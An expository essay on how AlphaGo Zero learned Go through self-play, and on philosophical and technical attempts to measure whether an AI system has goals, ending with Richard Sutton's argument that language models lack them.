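Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the 2017 program AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and never trained on a human game. It has a single network $f_\theta$ with two outputs, a list of move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner. It doesn't use rollouts. To generate training data, it plays against itself and runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position, it records the search probabilities $\pi$, which depend on how often the search visited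 each move, and later the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then lowers this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \pi^{\top}\log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If $v$ is 0.2 and the player wins, the error is 0.64, and if the player loses, it is 1.44. When a player wins 60% of the games from a position, the average result on this scale is 0.2, so the average error is lowest at $v = 0.2$.

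The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. Suppose the network gives move A 70% and move B 30%, and the search visits A once and B nine times. The targets are 10% and 90%, and the term equals −0.1 log 0.7 − 0.9 log 0.3, or about 1.12. It falls to its minimum of about 0.33 when the network also gives A 10% and B 90%.

The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's parameters, multiplied by a constant $c$ of 0.0001. It discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training positions.

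After each round of training, the search starts from better move probabilities and evaluations. It usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone, and those moves become the next training targets. The network's outputs are meaningless at first, but the result of a finished game is always correct because the program scores the final board by the rules. Accurate values can therefore spread back from the ends of games towards the opening, much as they spread outwards from the ball in the table of Mitchell's robot dog.

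The program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it keeps trying different moves. It also tests every new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and uses the new one to generate training games only if it wins more than 55% of the test games.

Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, capturing stones greedily. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured previously unknown variations. But it was slow to master "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, even though they are among the first things people learn in Go.

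### Beating the version that beat Lee Sedol

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time for each side. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while its opponent used 48.

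Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper, took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The 100–0 score alone is weak evidence for this, because the two programs also had different network designs. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network improved AlphaGo by more than 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A program with an advantage that large would win nearly every game, wherever its training data came from.

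A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. It used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from supervised learning on human games, so this match comes closer to testing whether such a start helps in the long run. Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts, which may have affected the result.

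### The same network trained on human games

For a direct comparison, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design for three days to predict the moves in the KGS games. They then tested it and the self-trained network on a separate collection of professional games. The human-trained network gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and the self-trained network in 49.0%. The larger self-trained network from the 40-day run reached 51.3%.

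The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-trained player overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-trained player ended up much stronger, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

The two networks in this comparison had the same structure and loss function, but different training data, meaning the positions, the moves to match and the results to predict. A better network design therefore can't explain why AlphaGo Zero played better. The result agrees with the two-move game, where the imitator kept the human mistakes.

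Still, the training data differed in several ways. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, far more than the human collection used for the 2016 system, and its later games were much better than those of the amateurs on KGS. When the researchers trained on human games, they also gave the first term of the loss only a hundredth of its usual weight to keep the network from memorising results. The experiment therefore shows that copying these people was worse than self-play, but not that copying a much better player would be.

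According to the text of an author manuscript of the paper, the human-trained network predicted the results of professional games better, but the manuscript's table shows the reverse, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-trained one. If the table is right, the self-trained network was worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. That would fit how each was trained, although the reduced weight on results would explain part of the gap.

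The 49% doesn't measure human error, because a position can have several equally good moves, and two perfect players could then disagree often. The same objection applies to the blogger Gavin's argument that the best human players must choose an inferior move at least half of the time, since AlphaGo Zero plays far beyond human ability and disagrees with professionals about half of the time. Gavin admits a different problem, that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves.

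### Where the targets come from

AlphaGo Zero complicates the contrast between supervised learners and reinforcement learners, because its training step closely resembles imitation. Training fits the network to a target for the move and a target for the result, just as it would fit a supervised learner to labels. The researchers trained the human-imitating network with the same loss, setting the target to 100% for the move the human had played. Someone who saw only the position and targets from one training step might not be able to tell which network was being trained.

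The difference is where the targets come from. A collection of human games stays the same however good the network gets. AlphaGo Zero's move targets come from its own search, which is much stronger than the network alone. In the tournament after the 40-day run, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, while the raw network playing its most probable move had 3,055. The search improves as the network does, so the targets stay better than the network's own moves. The other targets are the game results, which keep the network and the search from reinforcing each other's losing moves.

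In the first section's terms, the network's training objective is to predict the search's choices and the winner accurately, while winning is the given goal. That goal influences training through the result of each game and through the search, which favours moves with a high predicted chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero's whole loop of playing, searching and training is reinforcement learning, although the step that adjusts the network is ordinary supervised learning when taken by itself.

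To compare network designs, the researchers also trained four networks on a fixed set of 2 million games that AlphaGo Zero had played. All four were purely supervised learners, since they never influenced the games they learned from. But they were copying a player that had learned by playing to win, so they could learn its moves without playing any games in training. We can therefore infer less about a network's play from how it learned than we might expect, unless we also know who or what produced its examples.

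### Who wrote the win condition

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but it did not choose to play Go or to win at it. The researchers gave it the rules, including which moves are legal, when a game ends and how to score the final board. They also built the shape of the board into the network and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. They list these as the knowledge that someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game.

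The network can choose from only 362 moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing. AlphaGo Zero could make losing moves, and early in training it made them constantly, but no step in the program could change its goal from winning to losing. An engineer could make that change by reversing the sign of the game result, and the same algorithm would then learn to lose as skilfully as it could.

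The 2016 system also used its estimated chance of winning to decide when to resign, giving up when the estimate fell below 10%. AlphaGo Zero resigned during training to save computation on lost positions. The researchers set its threshold automatically so that fewer than 5% of the games it resigned were ones it could have won, and they checked this by switching off resignation in a tenth of the games.

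The exact goal AlphaGo was given probably also affected its style of play. Its designers rewarded only winning, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty, and training did not favor a large lead over a small, safe one. A reader of Gavin's blog recalls from a documentary about the Lee Sedol match that AlphaGo made very conservative moves even when it was ahead. The reader points out that people also play for enjoyment, and so might not play that way. A Go player may want to win by a large margin or try something new.

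Even in Go, the researchers had to decide what counted as winning. Human scoring rules don't determine a definite winner if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, as might happen in early self-play. The researchers therefore used Tromp–Taylor scoring during training and Chinese rules for the tournament games.

### Other games

AlphaZero (2017) applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Learning to Play* describes it as surprising that one design could play all three, since strong chess and shogi programs had until then depended on methods specific to each game. AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, although it made no use of the board's symmetries. Its chess search was selective, evaluating about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for the leading chess program Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi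 by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

MuZero (2019) could search without being given the rules. It used a learned model that predicts what matters for planning, such as the reward that a sequence of actions would bring. It also learned to play Atari video games. DeepMind had now stopped supplying first human games and then the rules for search, but MuZero's rewards still came from the games, whose designers had decided what scores a point.

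### The "era of experience"

David Silver, first author on both Go papers, and Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, draw a general lesson from this history in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can produce competence in many areas but probably not superhuman ability in most of them, because new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries aren't in the human data. They expect future systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years instead of in short conversations.

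Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have treated physical problems in Newtonian terms, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have treated them in religious terms. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton say a system that only imitates can't do this and will repeat the mistakes of its period.

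Their best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians over many years. Reinforcement learning then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that handles formal proofs. Like the 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaProof learned first from people, then from its own attempts.

They also distinguish two sources of reward. It can come from an expert who judges an action in advance, for example by reading a cake recipe, or from what happens afterwards, such as whether the people who eat the cake find it tasty. They call the second kind "grounded". They argue that a system rewarded by an expert's advance judgement can't discover a method the expert underrates. A professional asked to approve AlphaGo Zero's moves one by one might well have rejected the unfamiliar corner sequences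 it came to favour.

None of this would require a system to choose its own ultimate goals. In one design they sketch, a user asks for something broad, such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network then adjusts the reward according to how satisfied the user says they are. A person would still provide the goal, and the system would learn for itself how to achieve it, as AlphaGo Zero did.

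The obvious objection is that most real tasks don't have a score as clear as the one in Go. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier systems of this kind did not move from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended ones with many seemingly ill-defined rewards, which they say is partly why researchers turned to human data. In *Rewards for Robots*, Mitchell had already observed that reinforcement learning had its greatest successes in domains that a computer can simulate perfectly, and that skills learned in simulation transfer less well as the real environment gets more complex.

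They reply that the world is full of measurable signals, such as costs, exam results, energy use and crop yields, and that user feedback can correct a poorly chosen mixture of them. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the reward will match what people want. AlphaProof offers little evidence on this question, because a formal proof is either valid or not, so formal mathematics is more like Go than like improving someone's health.

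Speed is another difficulty. Silver and Sutton note that a system learning from physical experience has to wait for events to happen, and give the example of drug trials, which can't be completed overnight. AlphaGo Zero collected 4.9 million exact game results in three days. An assistant that helps someone learn Spanish might get two exam results a year from that person, although it could pool results from many learners.

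## How to tell whether a system has a goal

DeepMind gave AlphaGo the goal of winning, and anyone with the program's code could find the part that scores a win. It is harder to tell whether a system's behaviour itself aims at an outcome, and people disagree about this even for a thermostat. A thermostat turns the boiler on when the room is colder than the temperature on its dial and off when the room is warm enough, whether the cold comes from an open window or a frosty night. Its owner may say it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, while a repairer may say that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch.

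### Feedback

The owner's way of talking has some basis in engineering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They admit that this is vague, and use negative feedback to make it more precise. A system has negative feedback when its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next, so that it corrects its own errors. Their example is a torpedo that seeks its target. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

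Many machines don't meet the definition. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't move towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl doesn't qualify either, because the definition covers only objects that supply the energy for what they do. A thermostat, which the essay doesn't mention, fits the definition well when taken together with its boiler.

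The account also helps to explain why some systems miss their goals. A feedback machine that overshoots and then corrects too strongly will swing more and more widely. Similarly, when patients with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in deliberate movements.

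Feedback is harder to find in other behaviour that looks purposeful. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to adjust its movement to any new signal from the frog. Rosenblueth and colleagues still call the strike purposeful because the snake took aim before it began. The distance from a goal can also be hard to measure. A thermometer can show how far a room is from its target temperature, but during a game of Go, AlphaGo had only its own estimate of how close it was to winning.

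### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires, whatever its internal mechanism, if we can predict it well by treating it as though it had them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and a description of what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

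People use the intentional stance on each other all the time, predicting what someone will do from what they believe and want. Dennett thinks it also works on most mammals and even on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced that the danger has passed". In the same terms, a chess computer won't take your knight if it can work out that it would lose a rook by doing so, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough.

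Dennett's official criterion is that treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires must predict its behavior "reliably and voluminously". This excludes lightning, for which the strategy gave only one useful prediction in Dennett's own example. An electrician worked out how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second best.

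*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another way to separate animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and it is unlikely that any physiological description fits all of these cases and no others. They belong together only because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A description of a thermostat's switch covers every case of the thermostat's behavior, so saying that it wants something doesn't show anything more that those cases have in common.

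McCarthy's definition of intelligence mentions goals but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Sutton (2016) used the intentional stance to complete it in *The Definition of Intelligence*, which calls a system goal-achieving if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on the observer. A thermostat has a goal for its owner but not for its repairer. A chess program has the goal of checkmate for a weak opponent, who has no better way to predict its moves. It may have no goal for its programmer, who can predict its moves from the code if it doesn't look many moves ahead.

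Sutton presents this as Dennett's view, but their views differ. Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though we can discern it only by using the predictive strategy. The repairer's knowledge of the switch doesn't remove the pattern the owner relies on. On Sutton's view, the same machine can lose its goal when someone learns how it works. This would rarely happen with AlphaGo, since even its makers couldn't work out its moves from its parameters by hand. Realists such as the philosopher Nicholas Shea think a system can have a goal whether or not observers find it useful to say so.

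### Agent or device?

Several researchers have tried to replace judgements of usefulness with a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) asked how probable it is that an observed system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than "just a device". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method assumes an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and sometimes acts at random. The method considers many possible goals, initially giving simpler ones a higher probability, and then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever description, agent or device, better predicted the behaviour.

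Describing a system as an agent can be better than describing it as a device because the description can be shorter. As a simplified example, suppose a mouse passes 20 junctions in a maze, each with two ways to go, and takes the way to the cheese every time. We could describe the mouse as a device by listing its turn at each junction, which takes 20 bits. We could describe it as an agent by naming the square it is heading for, which takes 6 bits if the maze has 64 squares and the test supplies the route-finding procedure. If each extra bit halves a description's initial probability, as in the Legg–Hutter measure, the agent description starts out 2^14, or about 16,000, times as probable.

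The agent description predicts the turns slightly less well than the list of turns, which predicted them all with certainty, because it allows for mistakes. If the agent picks its way at random one time in ten, it goes the correct way 95% of the time at each junction, and the probability of 20 correct turns in a row is about 36%. The agent description is still about 5,900 times as probable as the device.

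The device description of a thermostat needs only two rules, on when cold and off when warm. Naming a target temperature makes the description no shorter, so the comparison gives little reason to call a thermostat an agent. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes made of squares.

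### What if actions had different effects?

In a 2001 note, Sutton called a thermostat "slightly mindlike" and recalled a contrast that William James drew in 1890. An air bubble rising through water stops when it meets an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place keeps trying until it finds a way around. The thermostat is more like the bubble, because it goes on closing the same switch even if the boiler breaks down.

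*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. To test whether a mouse is an agent, we could put it on a floor that carries it right when it steps left. A mouse that wants cheese should learn to step away from the cheese to reach it. A clockwork mouse that always turns towards the smell of cheese will keep missing it.

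We can test the thermostat by rewiring it so that its switch turns on an air conditioner instead of a boiler. When the room gets cold, it will close the switch as usual and make the room colder. So the thermostat by itself isn't an agent in this sense. The thermostat and its installer, counted as one system, are an agent, because the installer would notice the cold and fix the wiring.

Even with the boundary settled, the test needs a causal model that includes mechanism variables, which represent how the ordinary variables depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues object that mechanism variables are not defined. They show that the same mouse and cheese can be modelled with or without these variables, and that the test finds an agent only in the model that has them. They also object that the test gives only a yes or a no and is hard to run on a real system.

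### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives a degree. It starts from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps us predict what it does. They express the goal as a utility function $U$ and ask what behaviour we should expect from a system that optimises it. The answer must allow for different levels of skill, because a bad chess player also wants to win. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. Randomness here means entropy, which gives the measure its name, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

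$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid s_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of expected policies just described, $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $s_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes each decision, and $n_D$ is the number of options. To calculate the score, we find the policy in $\Pi_U$ that gives the highest average log-probability to the system's actual behavior, then subtract the average log-probability that uniform random guessing would give. The score is in nats if we use natural logarithms.

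When there is only one decision, the expected policies choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ represents skill. At $\beta = 0$, all actions are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on the best action.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The expected policy with $\beta = \log 2$ also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, so it fits best. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, while a uniform guess gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69.

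A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and they mention that we could give the score a minus sign in such cases. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would wrongly appear more goal-directed.

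In the two-move game from the first section, the reinforcement learner always plays the better move and scores 0.69 with respect to winning. The imitator, which plays the worse move 70% of the time, scores 0.08, or −0.08 with the optional sign. But if the imitator had copied people who always played the better move, it would score 0.69 too. The measure depends on what a system does and the situations it faces, not on how it was trained.

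MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards an outcome it can't affect. If no decision changes the expected utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility, and the most random of these policies chooses uniformly at random. Predicting the system's decisions from that utility is then no better than guessing, so its goal-directedness score is 0. For example, a weather forecaster scores 0 with respect to rain.

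For a system that follows instructions, the measure works only if the outcome includes the instruction. Suppose nurses send a hospital robot to each of ten floors equally often, and it always goes to the right one. The robot scores 0 for the goal of reaching the third floor, because knowing that goal doesn't help us predict where it will go. It scores the maximum, log 10 or 2.30 nats, for the goal of reaching whichever floor the nurse named.

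MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent should get from the top left corner to the top right. They gave it an ideal policy and then made the task easier by enlarging the goal. Its score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. An easier task lowers the score because more policies succeed at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. They also searched by computer for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, and that score stayed between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it had been given predicted its behaviour better.

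### A classifier that scores 2.22 out of 2.30

A machine in a sorting office reads handwritten digits and opens one of ten chutes depending on the digit it reports. Its makers trained it on human-labelled images. It is right 99% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong digits. Suppose the utility is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

The best-fitting expected policy assigns 99% probability to the correct digit and about 0.11% to each of the others. Its average log-probability is 0.99 log 0.99 + 0.01 log (0.01/9), or about −0.08. A uniform guess among ten digits gives −2.30, so the classifier scores about 2.22 nats, which is 97% of the maximum of 2.30. The mouse that gets its cheese four times in five scores 28% of its maximum.

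MacDermott and colleagues explicitly include classification among the tasks the measure covers, though someone who thinks that a supervised learner merely imitates could take this result as a refutation of the measure. The result is reasonable by Dennett's standard, because the postal workers can't predict the machine from its parameters but can predict it very well by assuming that it will get the digit right. If being goal-directed requires only that aiming at an outcome explains the behaviour well, a supervised learner can be goal-directed.

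MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this when they interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A description that doesn't mention a goal, such as "it reports 3 when it sees a 3", predicts the machine's behavior just as well. Orseau and colleagues include such device descriptions in their comparison, so a classifier would be less likely to count as an agent under their method.

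The score also depends on which outcome we choose. If the set of utility functions is rich enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score on its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. Whether a label is correct is only one step removed from the classifier's output. The forecaster from the second section, which has no goal, would also score highly on how well its forecasts match the weather.

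So the 2.22 nats show that a high score in familiar conditions can't distinguish a system that pursues an outcome from one that has learned the right response to each input. This limitation doesn't mean the measure is inaccurate.

Kenton's test could separate them because it changes the conditions. Suppose an engineer swaps two chutes, so that reporting a 3 now sends a letter to the place for 8s. To send the letter to the right place, the machine would have to report 8 for a 3. The trained classifier won't do this, since it has no information about where the letters go. Retraining it on the same labelled images wouldn't help, because the labels haven't changed. It would change only if people adapted to the swap themselves by relabelling the images to suit the new chutes.

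A reinforcement learner rewarded for each letter that arrives would also keep reporting 3 at first, but it would switch to 8 with further training. Whether it passes Kenton's test therefore depends on whether we count the training as part of the system. If we do, the test separates supervised learners from reinforcement learners roughly as many people want. If we test only the finished policies, both sorting machines fail.

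Other programs can pass the test without further training. The version of AlphaGo without a value network had learned only from human moves, but if an engineer had reversed the scoring rule in its search, it would have started to favor losing moves on its next turn. It would have lost clumsily, because its simulated games would still have copied people trying to win. Experiments on language models bear on whether imitation can produce something similar without an added search.

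### Absent cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. Many of their objections vary the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese. No route is then better than another for getting cheese, so a mouse that is looking for it may behave exactly like one that is wandering.

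MEG gives both of these mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score that any behaviour can get in this maze, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. They are right that we can't infer what the mouse wants from a score of 0. But MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure reflects the evidence in a set of variables, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. The practical remedy is to put some cheese in the maze and observe the mice again.

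In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem about outcomes beyond a system's influence may not apply here, depending on how we draw the causal model. We could say that the mouse's choice leads to different states that happen to have the same utility. The formula gives 0 either way, because if every policy has the same expected utility, uniform guessing is again the only expected policy. The score could rise above 0 only if the utility also depended on something the mouse can change, such as how long it takes to fall in.

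These cases raise the general problem of telling a lack of desire from a lack of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a proposal by Everitt and colleagues (2025) to measure what a system can do in controlled settings, then compare its behaviour with the best a system of that ability could do. A stone's failure to move towards cheese would then not be evidence of indifference, because the stone can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory handle both the stone and the black hole.

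Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese, or any cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. We can always add another condition to our description of the goal, and the behaviour so far may fit the old and new descriptions equally well.

We can often tell two possible goals apart by building a situation in which they call for different actions. If we replace the cheese with bread and a hungry mouse is just as eager, it probably wasn't after cheese specifically. MEG can sometimes help with the comparison, as in the cliff experiment, where the narrower goal fitted better than the wider one. But no series of tests could rule out every finer description of the goal.

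Human goals have the same limit, yet we don't usually conclude that people have no goals. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask, "How many?" The customer wants beans, but no particular number of them. Dennett argues that language often leads us to state our desires more precisely than we had them. If so, some questions about exactly what the mouse wants may have no answer, even though it clearly prefers cheese to an empty dish.

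Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If the two compete, the best move for each depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Game theory can handle such loops by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its own strategy alone. But this requires assuming in advance what kind of game the mice are playing, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

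One way around this is to treat the second mouse as part of the maze, with fixed reactions. We can then score the first mouse as before, and even bluffing counts as goal-directed if it lures the other mouse away and leaves more cheese. But MEG compares the first mouse's policy with other policies it might have had, and a real rival would have reacted differently to some of those, because it would learn to see through a trick it met too often. Fixing the rival's reactions ignores this, which is a serious gap for systems that spend much of their time dealing with people and other AI systems.

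Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of that, since they already say that the result depends on the choice of variables. That dependence doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, because two people who agree on the outcome and the utility function will both get 0.19 for the same mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures altogether. They want researchers to state their assumptions openly, and they recommend watching how systems behave over time in realistic simulations.

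### What behaviour can't settle

Suppose the cheese has always been under a small lamp. A mouse that runs towards the cheese every time scores 0.69 with respect to both cheese and lamps. More trials of the same kind won't show which one it is pursuing, so we have to move the lamp away from the cheese.

Any method that relies on observing a system is limited by how much its past behaviour reveals about what it will do in new environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt derive bounds on this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. The new environments are often the important ones for a safety test, and some may be too dangerous or expensive to try out.

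MacDermott and colleagues recognise the same weakness in MEG. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may take them to different parts of the environment. The researchers suggest combining MEG with interventions like those in Kenton's test, since a real goal should still predict behaviour after conditions change. MEG also requires running various policies in the system's environment, which may be impossible if the system is already in use. For complex systems, the calculation may become too large.

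### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour fits several goals, examining its internal workings might show which one it has. Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from these workings, though they didn't try to identify particular goals. They call a policy goal-directed if it is much more likely to come from choosing a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from choosing a policy at random. They then train a classifier to estimate which of the two procedures produced a given policy. If the classifier gives the first procedure a probability of 80%, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

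In a stricter version, the randomly chosen rewards are sparse, meaning only a few states give any reward. A policy usually has to look further ahead to collect such rewards, which Xu and Rivera regard as a sign of stronger goal-directedness.

The first experiment used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. Half of the policies were goal-directed, meaning optimal for some reward, and half were random. The most useful clue for telling them apart was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less and could reach more states.

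Next, they further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The loss counted every token for some copies and only one random token in each text for others. A classifier then learned to tell which loss a copy had been trained with from its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it correctly placed copies trained on ten random tokens per text between the other two kinds.

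The classifier had therefore detected a real difference in how the copies were trained, but it is much less clear that this difference was goal-directedness. A sparse reward makes an agent plan because it has to act well for many steps before it gets any reward. Counting fewer tokens in the loss doesn't create a need to plan, since the model is still learning to predict tokens from answers it is given, whether human-written or not. The experiment shows that activations can reveal how dense a model's training signal was. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

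Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work in general, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then used other programs to identify each network's task from its raw parameters. These programs did no better than chance. The result is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations instead of parameters and all their copies came from the same model. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that their detection programs may be at fault.

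El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found brain activity in mice that tracked an animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal need not represent its goal explicitly to reach it. If so, a search for a stored description of the goal could find nothing, even in an animal that reliably reaches it.

Researchers also have to train any such detector on examples already labeled as having a goal or not. They know the correct labels for artificial policies in tiny environments because they made the policies themselves. For a large trained network, they have to rely on how it was trained or how it behaves, the same evidence they hoped to improve on by looking inside the network.

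## Whether a system trained to imitate people can have goals

Language models are the most important test of the idea that a system trained to imitate people can't have goals. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, thinks this leaves them without a real goal. He explained why in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*.

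### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. His argument about language models runs roughly like this:

1. A goal is about changing the world.
2. A system that predicts the next token doesn't influence what that token will be.
3. So predicting the next token isn't a substantive goal, and a language model has no other.
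4. Without a goal, nothing makes one answer better than another.
5. So a language model has no standard for the right thing to say.

Sutton told Patel, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, a reinforcement learner has a standard for judging actions, because the right action is the one that gets reward.

He uses the conclusion to argue against a common defence of imitation, that it gives a system a good starting point for later learning by trial and error. In his view, prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, so there has to be a truth to guess at. He also says that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen.

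Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to answer and get a prediction. Sutton didn't accept this as a prediction in any substantive sense, because nothing in the model changes if the user answers differently. Patel thought that something does change within a conversation, and gave the example of a model that writes out one approach to a maths problem, writes that it is wrong and starts on another. Sutton then said that language models have no goals. Patel answered that next-token prediction is their goal, but agreed that it isn't a goal about the external world.

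Patel's strongest reply was about what happens after pretraining. Language models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he said that such a model does seem to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton conceded that in mathematics the models "can have a goal to find the proof", and that they are in some way given that goal. He maintained his objection for the physical world, where a system has to learn consequences from experience, whereas it can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions.

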